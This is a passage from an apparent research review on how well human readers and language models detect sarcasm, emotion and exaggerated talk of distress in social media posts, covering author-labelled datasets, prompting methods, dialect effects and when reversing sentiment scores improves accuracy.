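Oprea and Magdy built *iSarcasm* to avoid relying on tags or readers. They asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones. Users also had to explain and reword the sarcastic tweet, which made it harder to call a tweet sarcastic merely because the survey required one. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, so that nobody could write one on the spot, and the researchers discarded surveys that took less than three minutes.

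They received 1,236 sarcastic tweets, of which 777 remained after quality checks and a linguist's rejection of tweets with unclear or unconvincing explanations. Adding 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets brought the dataset to 4,484. The checks were much stricter for sarcastic tweets, removing over a third of them but only one of the non-sarcastic tweets, which nobody had to explain.

Three outside readers then labelled the tweets in the test set, and the majority decided:

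| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm (recall 0.701), and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were not meant that way (precision 0.550), giving an F1 of 0.616. They also disagreed among themselves, with kappas of 0.36 to 0.39 between pairs of readers. The kappa between the authors and the readers' majority vote, calculated from the table, is higher, at about 0.51, which suggests that inconsistency among readers is part of the problem and that voting reduces it.

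Oprea and Magdy also tested seven neural networks of the kinds that led the field up to 2018, before transformers became standard. These models had reached F1 scores of up to 0.874 on older datasets, but none scored above 0.364 on *iSarcasm*. The best one found 69 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, but it labelled about 290 tweets as sarcastic in total. Labelling every tweet as sarcastic would have given an F1 score of about 0.32.

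Some of that fall is due to the base rate. The 0.874 comes from a hashtag-labelled dataset in which more than half the tweets were sarcastic, so labelling every tweet sarcastic would score about 0.72. But readers judged only about 20% of the retrieved Riloff tweets sarcastic, about the same share as in *iSarcasm*, and models scored 0.67 to 0.74 on them. If Oprea and Magdy calculated those scores in the same way (they give only the F1), the scarcity of sarcasm cannot fully explain the fall. They suspect that the sarcasm in older datasets was biased or obvious.

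Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, made a similar comparison with newer models and a second language. They used 1,400 English and 1,400 Arabic texts with author labels, 200 of them sarcastic in each language, and had five native speakers label every text. The trained models were the winners of a 2022 competition, which combined several transformers. These are the F1 scores for the sarcastic label:

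| | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Individual readers | 0.523 | 0.525 |
| Majority of five readers | 0.613 | 0.665 |
| Best trained model | 0.605 | 0.563 |

The English majority score is almost identical to the one for *iSarcasm*, which makes it less likely that either was a fluke. The best English model scored nearly as well as the majority, but it missed more sarcasm and raised fewer false alarms. The readers labelled 325 texts sarcastic, 161 of them correctly, while the model labelled 223 sarcastic, 128 of them correctly.

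When the clue was in the text, readers rarely missed the sarcasm. They missed one of the 42 sarcastic texts whose wording clashed with the feeling it implied, but 14 of the 50 that required some knowledge of the author. They also saw sarcasm in sincere remarks such as "good for her", which could be sincere or sarcastic without the surrounding conversation. In a separate test, Abu Farha and colleagues showed readers a sarcastic text next to its author's plain version, and the majority identified the sarcastic one 97% of the time in English. So the wording usually contains some hint, but the hint is much easier to use when readers know that exactly one of the two texts is sarcastic.

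### How well readers recognise emotions

Readers are worse at identifying emotions than sarcasm, and have many more possible answers to choose from. Li and colleagues collected 729 posts from 123 authors in the United States, who ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, from a list of 27 or "neutral". Six readers did the same for each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author in at least two of these. The researchers took a majority vote within each group of three, and a separate one among five LLMs from 2023 and 2024.

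| Compared with authors' labels | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar readers | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Dissimilar readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The LLMs scored higher overall because of their recall. Their precision was no better than that of similar readers, and they often selected more emotions than the author did. They labelled 0.1% of posts neutral, compared with 6.3% for authors. But similar readers did as well as the LLMs or better on sadness, grief and curiosity. This is important for finding people in distress, because sadness and grief are more relevant to that task than most of the other 25 emotions.

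Readers who shared the author's background identified emotions slightly better than those who didn't. Li and colleagues also told the LLMs the author's age group, gender and race, which improved their results by a statistically significant but tiny amount. Merging the 27 emotions into six broad groups, with "neutral" kept separate, raised F1 to 0.47 for similar readers, 0.45 for dissimilar readers and 0.54 for LLMs. Confusion between similar emotions, such as joy and excitement, therefore explains only part of the error.

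These scores do not measure how well people read text alone, because 56% of the posts included images. Li and colleagues describe the authors' labels as reports of a private state, but the authors were asked which emotions their posts expressed, not which ones they had felt. The gap between readers' labels and what authors felt may well be wider than the table suggests.

Bagdon and colleagues found a similar problem with only six emotions to choose from. Individual readers had an F1 of 0.47 against the authors' labels for the emotion expressed, and a majority vote of three readers had 0.48. Voting had helped far more with sarcasm, perhaps because readers of emotional posts tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct. The readers in this study agreed more with one another (F1 0.57) than with the authors. Their descriptions of the event behind a post also resembled each other's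 more than the author's.

Readers judged authors' emotions much more accurately when they understood the event behind the post. Bagdon and colleagues split the cases into quarters by how closely the reader's description of the event matched the author's. Readers' F1 was 0.34 in the quarter with the poorest match and 0.61 in the quarter with the best. Models also improved, from 0.51 to 0.60, when the researchers trained and tested them on the authors' descriptions of events instead of the posts, so the posts apparently left out some of what a reader needs. Readers' F1 also fell by 0.25 on posts whose main expressed emotion differed from the one the author had felt.

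Readers seem to underestimate writers' emotions more often than they overestimate them. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) analyses 43,200 Japanese posts that the writers and three readers rated for eight emotions, from 0 to 3. The readers tended to give lower ratings than the writers, and to see a single emotion where the writers reported several. The paper uses the term "hidden anger" for posts in which the writer's anger rating is at least two points above the readers'. In one example, the writer rated the anger at 3 and all three readers rated it at 0.

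### Can authors be wrong about their own posts?

All these comparisons treat the author's label as correct. *Donate or Create?* (2025) supports this approach, arguing that labels taken directly from authors remove incorrect inference as a source of error. But authors have limited memory and insight, and they may want to look better than they did at the time.

Forgetting could be a serious problem for *iSarcasm*, because more than half of its tweets predate 2019 and the oldest is from 2008. Someone rereading their own tweet after eleven years has to guess what they meant, much as any other reader would.

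Research on speech suggests that when people label their own emotions may affect how closely they agree with observers. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, compared two collections of recordings in which both speakers and observers had rated how negative or positive the speaker felt. Agreement, measured by concordance correlation (1 for identical ratings, 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.30 in the collection where speakers rated themselves straight after talking and 0.78 in the one where they did so after watching the recording. El-Tawil and colleagues think timing is the likely reason, but the second collection consisted of acted conversations, in which people presumably meant their emotions to show. If timing is responsible, authors who label old posts will tend to agree with outside readers, and studies that rely on such labels will underestimate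 how often readers misjudge authors.

People who label their own posts could be influenced by how they want to appear. Someone whose remark caused offence may decide afterwards that it was sarcastic, and someone embarrassed about having been upset may leave out the sadness. Bagdon and colleagues acknowledge that wishful or faulty recall may have affected what people in their study reported about the events behind their posts.

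The author's label carries special weight for sarcasm because intended sarcasm depends on what the author meant, but the label can still be wrong. Abu Farha and colleagues describe a post in which someone complains of losing a follower after mentioning that they were unwell, then asks, in effect, whether everyone doesn't just love Twitter. The author labelled it non-sarcastic, but the readers and the model called it sarcastic, and Abu Farha and colleagues suspect that the label was a mistake. *iSarcasm*, where authors did not have to justify their non-sarcastic labels, could easily contain similar cases, so some of the 50 tweets that its readers "wrongly" called sarcastic may have been sarcastic.

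Li and colleagues had two researchers flag any of the authors' emotion labels that the post could not reasonably justify, and a third settle disagreements. They flagged 9.2% of the labels. Mistakes on that scale cannot explain the readers' F1 of 0.32, because readers who matched the authors on every other post would have scored around 0.9. However, the researchers were also outside readers, so the check depends on the kind of judgement that the study calls into question. It would also miss a label that suited the post but not the author's real feelings. Li and colleagues kept the flagged posts because a label that looks wrong may still be true. Having authors label the same posts twice, some weeks apart, would show how stable their answers are, but neither Li and colleagues nor Oprea and Magdy report doing this.

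Author labels are imperfect, and nobody knows exactly how imperfect they are for emotions. They are still a better standard than reader labels for what the author meant or felt, because readers who disagree with an author usually have less information.

### What a model can learn from reader labels

A model trained on reader labels learns to predict how readers would label a text. With enough examples, it can average out careless or eccentric readers and become more reliable than any one of them. For some purposes, researchers want to predict how readers interpret a text. Oprea and Magdy mention hate speech detection, where it matters how an audience takes a post.

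A model trained on readers' labels cannot use them to detect the readers' mistakes, and more labels of the same kind would not help. If it reproduced the majority vote on the *iSarcasm* test tweets perfectly, it would score 1.0 against the readers' labels but 0.616 against the authors' own.

Suppose 100 people post that they are fine, just tired, and 20 of them are in distress. If readers label all 100 posts as showing no distress, a model trained on those labels will put the probability of distress close to zero. A model trained on the authors' own labels could put it at about 20%. It still could not tell which 20 people are in distress, because the words are the same.

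Reader labels also make a model look better in tests. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, asked people to respond to imagined situations, such as a friend giving them a watering can when they own no plants. The writers rated how sarcastic their own 7,040 responses were, and other people rated the same responses. Three transformers from 2018 to 2021 (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) scored 0.69 to 0.73 when trained and tested on reader labels, and 0.65 to 0.68 on author labels. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that the models resemble observers, who have only outward cues to a speaker's motives. The gap may also exist because the reader labels drew on several people's ratings and each author label on only one.

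The gap was much wider when El-Tawil and colleagues trained models on observers' ratings of podcasts and tested them on monologues that the speakers had rated right after talking. Two transcript-based models' predictions of how negative or positive the speaker was had a concordance correlation of 0.62 to 0.64 with observers' ratings, but only about 0.31 with the speakers' own. Their predictions of how calm or excited the speakers felt had a correlation close to zero with the speakers' ratings.

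The models did far better on monologues about things that mattered to the speaker. gpt-oss-20B, a small LLM from 2025 with no extra training for the task, scored 0.8 on how negative or positive the speakers felt in the most personal monologues. The models' scores fell to near zero for the least personal ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the same LLM had also rated how personal each monologue was, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those ratings for obvious errors. The pattern is still plausible, since people reveal more about their feelings when they talk openly about a divorce than when they get through a terrible week by chatting about the weather.

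## How well models detect sarcasm

A sarcasm detector has a narrower task than an emotion classifier because it only judges whether a writer meant the words sincerely. A sentiment program can use the result to correct its score. Detectors have improved greatly since 2013, but they still label many sincere posts as sarcastic. Where sarcasm is rare, using them to correct scores can make the scores less accurate overall.

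### From phrase lists to fine-tuned models

One early method looks for a positive phrase beside an unpleasant situation. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2013 paper by Ellen Riloff's team. The program needs a list of positive phrases and a list of situations people dislike. It would find "thanks" on the positive list when it processed the tweet thanking a manager for a Sunday shift. If the other list included being scheduled for a Sunday, it would flag the tweet as sarcastic. Otherwise it would detect only gratitude. Longer lists catch more sarcasm, but they can't distinguish this tweet from one in the same words by a student who needs the money and is sincerely grateful for the shift.

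A program needs information from outside the tweet to tell the student from the sarcastic employee. It can convert the author's earlier tweets into numerical features and give these to the classifier along with the new tweet. Repeated complaints about weekend work would make sarcasm more likely, and a plea for extra hours would make it less likely. The conversation can also help, for example if a friend has just asked whether the author got Sunday off for a wedding.

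Such context can also lead a model to learn who tends to be sarcastic instead of what makes a remark sarcastic. *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion* (2025) describes this problem in sitcom dialogue and notes that information about characters is often unavailable outside such datasets. A classifier that relied on the employee's history of complaining would have a similar problem when a stranger posted the Sunday tweet.

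Fine-tuning does not require handwritten lists. Researchers start with a language model that has already learned general patterns from a large amount of text. They give it posts labelled sarcastic or sincere, compare its answers with the labels, and adjust its weights to make the correct answers more probable. After enough examples, the model may associate thanks for weekend work with sarcasm, even if no training post mentions a Sunday shift.

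Majer, Barić and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Aspect Evaluation Framework for Synthetic Data*, fine-tuned three transformers released between 2018 and 2020 on tweets labelled by the people who wrote them, half of which were sarcastic. The best, BERTweet, had an average F1 of 0.70, and BERT had 0.53. Two small LLMs did worse than BERTweet when given only instructions: Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.56 and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.37. Both reached 0.73 when the prompt included two labelled examples. The differences between individual models were not statistically significant, so the ranking is uncertain, but Gemma's improvement suggests that a small LLM may be better at detecting sarcasm than its score with instructions alone indicates.

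Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) reports that, without extra training, a version of the LLM behind ChatGPT correctly classified about 70% of Reddit comments marked "/s", compared with 83% for a panel of five people in an earlier study.

### Asking an LLM to reason about intent

*SarcasmBench*, a 2024 comparison, found that GPT-4 did worse than smaller fine-tuned models. Its other main finding, as summarised in *The Register Gap* (2026), was that asking an LLM to reason step by step could make its answers worse. The proposed explanation was that people recognise sarcasm by combining many clues at once rather than by following a chain of logical steps.

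Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, tested this explanation by comparing several kinds of prompt. One, which they call chain of contradiction, has three steps. For the Sunday tweet, they would go roughly like this:

1. The LLM identifies the surface sentiment from keywords, phrases and emojis. "Thanks" makes it positive.
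2. It works out the true intention from rhetorical devices, style, punctuation and common sense. Few people want to work on a Sunday, so the author is probably complaining.
3. It compares the two. They don't match, so the tweet is probably sarcastic.

Another prompt has the LLM check for sarcasm using ten types of cue, including keywords, punctuation, cultural background and emotional contrast. The LLM might start with the word "thanks" and judge whether that alone is enough to decide with more than 95% confidence. If not, it picks the most useful remaining cue, perhaps common knowledge about weekends, and tries again. In an alternative method, the LLM classifies the text using each of several random sets of cues, and the majority vote decides the result.

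The most elaborate method has the LLM describe the linguistic, contextual and emotional cues separately. It then combines the LLM's internal representations of those descriptions and feeds the result back into the LLM. This requires access to the LLM's internals, so Yao and colleagues could use it only with the two smaller LLMs.

They ran the tests on two collections of online debate posts, a set of tweets from 2018 and a set of sitcom dialogues. These are the average macro F1 scores:

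| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Chain of contradiction | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Cues chosen one at a time | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Vote over random sets of cues | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Mathematically combined cues | – | – | 0.65 | 0.68 |

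General reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score a lot, while the three specific steps raised it a little. Claude's small average gain from those steps came mostly from the tweets, where its score rose from 0.75 to 0.82. On one of the debate collections, its score fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The steps may therefore work better on short posts like the Sunday tweet than on longer arguments.

Yao and colleagues take the results for the smaller models as evidence that sarcasm detection isn't sequential. The high scores in the last row are weak evidence for this because only that method involved training on labelled examples, and the training alone could account for much of the gain. The vote over random cues is a fairer comparison, and it clearly beat the chain of contradiction on Llama, but the chain scored higher on GPT-4o and Claude. The best way to prompt a model seems to depend on the model, and we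 can learn little from these scores about how people recognise sarcasm.

All the prompting methods that needed no training tended to find sarcasm where there was none. They were too sensitive to negative information, exaggeration, rhetorical devices and harmful words, all of which also occur in sincere complaints. *Commander-GPT* (2025) describes a prompting method that tended to treat hashtags as signs of sarcasm. It also gives an example of the opposite error, in which step-by-step prompting missed the sarcasm in a tweet calling a visitor centre "hopping". The tweet was sarcastic only if the centre was quiet, which the text didn't mention.

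### Models from late 2026

Zhang and Yu (2026), in *Emo-Jev*, tested five newer LLMs on the same 784 tweets from 2018 that Yao and colleagues had used, and on 1,400 tweets with author labels. They asked each model either for the label alone or for some analysis first. None of the models had extra training or examples. The scores are macro F1:

| Model | 2018 tweets, label only | 2018 tweets, analysis first | Author-labelled tweets, label only | Author-labelled tweets, analysis first |
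|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-mini | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

On the 2018 tweets, all five newer models scored well above GPT-4o, which got 0.63 when asked for a label alone. Several of the five are their makers' cheaper models, and stronger ones may do better. The lower scores on the author-labelled tweets are unsurprising, since only one in seven is sarcastic and some of the sarcasm depends on facts only the author's friends would know.

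Analysing first made little difference to most of the models, helped Qwen on the harder test and hurt DeepSeek on both. Zhang and Yu also tried a list of cues with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for fixed questions instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.84 and 0.71 on the two tests when asked only whether a tweet was sarcastic. The scores fell to 0.76 and 0.63 when the researchers instead averaged its probabilities for two separate questions, one about a clash between wording and implied meaning and the other about signs such as exaggerated praise. Breaking the problem into parts can evidently discard information that a direct judgement uses.

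Macro F1 doesn't show how many sincere tweets these models misread. The author-labelled test, on which Abu Farha and colleagues compared readers with trained models, contains 200 sarcastic tweets. Gemini's accuracy of 84.8% and its macro F1 imply that it found about 188 of them but also called about 201 sincere tweets sarcastic, so more than half of the tweets it labelled sarcastic were sincere. Its F1 for the sarcastic label was therefore about 0.64, slightly above the 0.61 for a majority vote of five readers. By this measure, a cheap LLM from 2026 is as good as a small panel of people at spotting a stranger's sarcasm.

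### Why stories and real speech give opposite results

Some tests give models the facts that a tweet leaves out. In *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy used 56 short stories that each end with a remark. Each story has one version where the remark is sincere and another where it is sarcastic, and sometimes the two differ by a single word, such as "slowly" instead of "quickly". A similar pair for the Sunday tweet would have the employee wanting extra shifts in one version and missing a sister's wedding in the other.

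OpenAI's o3 answered 93.3% of the questions about sarcasm correctly, compared with 91.5% for people and 84.8% for GPT-4. The models also answered questions about the events in the stories, so the researchers could check whether a wrong answer came from misunderstanding the plot. GPT-4 got 89.3% of those right, so misunderstanding the plot only partly explains its trouble with sarcasm.

The human score may be too low to use as a standard. Few people took part, they were not native speakers of English, and some may not have known the rules of the sports in the stories. Tamás and colleagues accept that they cannot conclude o3 outperforms people in general.

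If cheerful words after a bad event are always sarcastic in stories of this kind, a model can do well by looking for that clash, much as the phrase-list programs did, without considering what the speaker is trying to achieve. The employee might dread the Sunday shift but thank the manager politely to stay on good terms. The thanks would be insincere but not sarcastic, because the employee wants the manager to believe them.

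*Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Sun and Guan, 2026) compares 300 people with ten LLM setups, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, using ten stories with 14 versions each. In one version of one story, two singers perform badly and one tells the other that they were superb, which is irony. In another, she says the same thing to a strict director who might dismiss her, which is a lie. In a third, she says it to someone who missed the show and cannot know that it went badly.

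The models recognised 99% of the ironic remarks, and people recognised 87%. But the models also labelled 67% to 78% of the non-ironic remarks as ironic, while people mislabelled 38%. Judging from the counts, about 40 of the 60 non-ironic stories involved a lie or a listener who didn't know the facts. A model that called all 40 of these ironic and made no other mistakes would have a false positive rate of 67%, the same as the lowest rate among the models.

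The models detected the lies. When a story made the lie explicit, their average estimate that the speaker wanted to be believed rose from 0.14 to 0.91, a bigger change than in people's ratings. But they made little use of this when judging irony. The stories were in Chinese and used only ten plots, so the exact rates may not carry over to English posts. Still, the result suggests that a prompt for detecting sarcasm should explicitly tell the model to judge whether the author expects readers to realize the words aren't sincere. This could also help distinguish sarcasm from masking.

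Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, report a much worse failure, with models almost perfect on machine-written sarcasm but no better than guessing on human speech. The researchers attribute this to shortcut learning. Text from an LLM tends to be more predictable than text from a person, and the models relied on these statistical regularities instead of the clues that make a remark ironic. If a machine wrote a thousand variations on the Sunday tweet, many might share the same phrases, and a detector could do well by matching them, without the knowledge of weekends needed to see the irony.

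Differences in the test material explain much of the conflict with Tamás and colleagues' findings. Their stories state the relevant facts, which people in a real conversation often leave unsaid because everyone present knows them. The same remark also appears in both the sarcastic and the sincere version of a story, so a model cannot tell the two apart by the remark's wording. The shortcut that Mahato and colleagues describe would therefore be of little use for the remarks themselves.

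However, the difference in material does not explain why models would do no better than guessing. With a simple prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 0.75 on both human-written tweets and human-written sitcom dialogue, and Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 0.87 on the tweets. Majer and colleagues also found that machine-written tweets were easier for a model to learn than real ones, but adding them to real training tweets improved sarcasm detection by up to 15%. The collapse that Mahato and colleagues observed is good reason to distrust high scores on machine-written tests, but it is not good evidence that LLMs in general cannot detect human sarcasm.

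### Other varieties of English, mixed languages and speech

Most standard tests use American English, according to *‘Are you joking, mate?’*, an article in Pearls and Irritations by a researcher who has tested models on Australian, Indian and British English. High scores on those tests may be a poor guide to how well models detect sarcasm in other varieties, whose speakers might use words that a model has rarely seen.

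In *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) tested two small LLMs on 150 sarcastic texts in each of American, Australian and Indian English. With a plain instruction, Gemma 3 12B recognised 97% of the American texts, 70% of the Australian ones and 59% of the Indian ones. Llama 3.2 3B recognised 61%, 55% and 49%. Gemma's gap is large enough to take seriously, although the texts differed in length as well as dialect, with the Australian ones averaging 48 words and the Indian ones 14.

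Telling Gemma where a text came from raised its score for Indian English by only two percentage points. Letting it search the web raised that score from 59% to 85%, mainly because it far less often replied that it needed more context. Web search helped little with Australian English and slightly lowered the American score. A search can explain a local expression or event, but it presumably can't show whether this employee wanted to work on Sunday.

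*Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the prompt that produced the best results. It instructs the model to consider the implied meaning, make a preliminary judgement and then reflect on it. With Singh and colleagues' version, Gemma recognised 94% of the Australian texts and 91% of the Indian ones. But every text in the test was sarcastic, so these figures measure only recall. One step in the prompt also requests a tentative explanation of the sarcasm, which may bias the model towards finding it. Without sincere texts, the test cannot show how much of the improvement comes from better detection and how much from a greater tendency to label any text sarcastic.

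*The Register Gap* notes that Nigerian writers often signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English into Pidgin, which English-only tests cannot capture. For posts that mix Hindi and English, fine-tuning can matter more than model size. A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small transformer, reached 84% accuracy and beat the larger Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, which were prompted with instructions or a few examples.

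If the employee said the Sunday tweet aloud, a flat or exaggerated "thanks" could show whether it was sarcastic. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how audio affects sarcasm detection by Qwen2.5-Omni, a 2025 model that accepts text, audio and video. Adding audio to the transcript raised the model's macro F1 from 0.54 to 0.62 on English sitcom dialogue but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.55 on Chinese stand-up comedy.

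The errors show why the effects differed. With audio, the model caught 23 sarcastic English remarks that it had missed in the transcript, but wrongly flagged 11 sincere ones that it had got right. In Chinese, it caught 34 more sarcastic remarks but wrongly flagged 43 more sincere ones. A lively voice can express enthusiasm as well as sarcasm, and comedians probably use one much of the time. Adding video to the audio improved the English score little, but the model received only still frames, which lose most gestures and changes of expression.

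Fine-tuning on each dataset raised the scores to 0.70 for English and 0.80 for Chinese, so the recordings contained useful cues that the model had not been using. The English figure needs some caution because *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion* identifies canned laughter as another shortcut in sitcom recordings, and an employee's manager would not have that clue.

### When reversing the score helps

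Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the Sunday tweet positive and a detector then flags it as sarcastic. Reversing the score corrects the error. But if the detector also flags the student's sincere thanks, reversing that score creates a new error. Reversing the scores of flagged posts improves overall accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it creates.

Let s be the share of posts that are sarcastic. The classifier gets the polarity right on a share a of literal posts and a share b of sarcastic ones. The detector flags a share r of sarcastic posts (its recall) and a share f of literal posts (its false positive rate).

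Only flagged posts change. Among flagged sarcastic posts, a share b was right before the reversal and 1 − b is right afterwards, a gain of 1 − 2b. Among flagged literal posts, the share that is right falls from a to 1 − a, a loss of 2a − 1. Reversing the scores therefore helps only if

s × r × (1 − 2b) > (1 − s) × f × (2a − 1)

The formula assumes that every post is either positive or negative, that sarcasm always reverses the polarity, and that the detector is equally likely to flag a post whether or not the classifier's first answer was right.

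Suppose 5% of posts are sarcastic and a classifier is right on 85% of literal posts. It might plausibly be right on 27% of sarcastic ones, as Maynard and Greenwood's program was without its sarcasm rules. If a detector finds 60% of the sarcasm and the label of every flagged post is reversed, accuracy on the sarcastic posts it finds rises from 27% to 73%, which adds 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.0138 to overall accuracy. Accuracy on literal posts flagged by mistake falls from 85% to 15%. If f is the share of literal posts flagged, this subtracts 0.95 × f × 0.70 = 0.665f. Reversing the labels therefore improves overall accuracy only if f is below 0.0138 / 0.665, or about 2%.

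None of the detectors tested on the 1,400 author-labelled tweets comes close to that. This table shows what would happen to 1,000 posts from the same stream if each detector kept the recall and false positive rate that it had in the test:

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Net gain on sarcastic posts | Net loss on literal posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five readers | 81% | 14% | 19 | 91 |
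| Best trained model from 2022 | 64% | 8% | 15 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, analysis first | 94% | 17% | 22 | 111 |

The classifier would be right on 821 of the 1,000 posts if none of its answers were reversed. Reversing its answers on the posts Gemini flags as sarcastic would reduce that to about 731, even though Gemini has the highest recall of the three models. The older model lowers the total least because it wrongly flags the fewest posts. Even a perfect detector would add only 23 correct answers, because there are 50 sarcastic posts and the classifier already gets some of them right.

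With these values of s, a and b, a detector would have to flag sarcastic posts at about 29 times the rate it flags literal ones. For Gemini, the ratio is less than 6. If a detector gives a probability, its users can require a higher one before reversing a score, which lowers both recall and false positives. That would help if the most confident alerts were nearly always right. False positives also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Gao and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to identify types of sarcasm in sitcom dialogue, it labelled about 9% of the sincere remarks as sarcastic with a step-by-step prompt and 34% with a prompt about emotions.

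Reversal works better where sarcasm is common. With Gemini's error rates and the same classifier, reversal would start to help once more than about 21% of posts were sarcastic. In Maynard and Greenwood's collection of tweets tagged #sarcasm, nearly every tweet contained sarcasm, which helps explain why their rules raised accuracy so much there.

Real posts may also depart from the formula's assumptions. For example, if the detector mostly catches obvious sarcasm that the classifier already scores correctly, reversing those scores will gain less than the formula predicts. If false alarms fall mainly on literal posts that the classifier has scored wrongly, the loss will be smaller than predicted.

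Under the formula's assumptions, reversing a classifier's answer when sarcasm is detected cannot help once the classifier is right on more than half of sarcastic posts. An LLM asked for the author's intended sentiment may well be that accurate. If it has already correctly labelled the Sunday tweet a complaint, reversing its answer after a correct sarcasm alert would change the label to gratitude.

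## Jokes and exaggeration about despair

Exaggeration can make a trivial complaint look like severe distress. Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*, mention people who tweet that they want to kill themselves because they dislike a television programme or can't find their favourite brand of crisps. A sentiment classifier would be right to score the crisps tweet as negative, but a program that grades distress could rank it among the most severe.

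### Words borrowed from illness and death

Hyperbole is the second most common kind of figurative language after metaphor, according to *A Match Made in Heaven* (2023), but researchers have studied it much less than metaphor or sarcasm. People so often talk of killing themselves to express disgust, sadness or anger that they shorten the phrase to "kms", as Govorov, Solondaev and Ivanova (2025) note in *Perception of depressive and suicide memes with different types of punchlines*. Names of disorders have also entered everyday speech. *Psychiatry on Twitter*, an analysis of psychiatric terms in French tweets, found misuse in 45% of 3,040 cases. "Bipolaire" was among the most frequent terms. "Dépression" was misused less than words for psychosis, so a model's risk of error depends partly on which of these words it relies on.

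A classifier will overestimate the risk in exaggerated posts if its training data contain these words mainly in their serious sense. It learns that "kill myself" is strong evidence of risk but does not learn to give weight to the crisps. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) describes a dataset that could have this effect. Two coders sorted 37,821 posts into two classes. Suicidal posts contain an overt intention, a plan or a past attempt, while non-suicidal posts contain discussion of public matters or casual chat "without any mention of suicidal ideation". The crisps tweet fits neither description because it mentions suicide without meaning it. If the non-suicidal class contains few such jokes, a model can score well by detecting the topic of suicide, and will then flag jokes about it.

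More varied training data should help when the rest of the post reveals the exaggeration. *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures* (2024) points out that the same words can be literal when they describe a stone castle and hyperbole when they describe a sandcastle. A post that consists only of "kms" has no such context to show whether the writer is exaggerating.

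### When "lol" makes a complaint look mild

The opposite error occurs when someone with a real complaint adds "lol", a laughing emoji or a cheerful phrase, perhaps to avoid worrying anyone or sounding sorry for themselves. Word lists count "lol" as positive, which is why VADER gave a clearly positive score to a complaint about a bad day. A trained model can learn the same association, because most posts with a laughing emoji are presumably about something funny. If its training data also includes many jokes about dying, it may learn to lower its estimate of distress whenever a post includes laughter. That would be correct for the crisps example, but it would lead the model to underestimate the distress of someone who makes light of being ill.

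Two studies of health posts, both from before LLMs could reliably classify text from instructions, include examples of this kind. The earlier one, *Figurative Usage Detection of Symptom Words to Improve Personal Health Mention Detection* (2019), tried to detect tweets in which people reported that they or someone they knew had a health condition. Figurative language was a known source of mistakes in this task. Both annotators judged the word figurative in 53% of a sample of tweets containing "cough" or "breath".

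The researchers therefore built a detector for figurative use. For each symptom word, it gathered a set of related words and calculated the average similarity between the tweet's words and that set. Tweets that scored below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as figurative. The researchers combined this detector with a neural network in two ways. In the first, the program ruled out every tweet the detector marked as figurative, and the network classified the rest. In the second, the network received the detector's result as an additional input.

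The network alone had an average F1 of 49.3 out of 100. Ruling out tweets labelled "figurative" lowered this to 44.5, while using that label as a clue raised it to 51.5. The drop came from recall, which fell from 44% to about 37%, while precision hardly changed. Ruling out tweets therefore discarded real reports of illness without making the remaining alerts more reliable. Reversing sentiment scores after detecting sarcasm has the same weakness.

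One of the remaining errors is the tweet ending in "lol", whose author was trying to get over depression and wanted reasons to leave the house. The paper classes it as sarcasm and humour, noting that the author was joking but meant "depression" literally. Nobody tested whether the program would have classified the tweet correctly without "lol", so it may not have caused the error. Even a perfect detector of figurative words would only have shown that the depression was real, and the program would still have had to work out what "lol" meant. The annotators treated exaggeration similarly, counting a threat to cough up one's entire lungs as literal because the person does have a cough.

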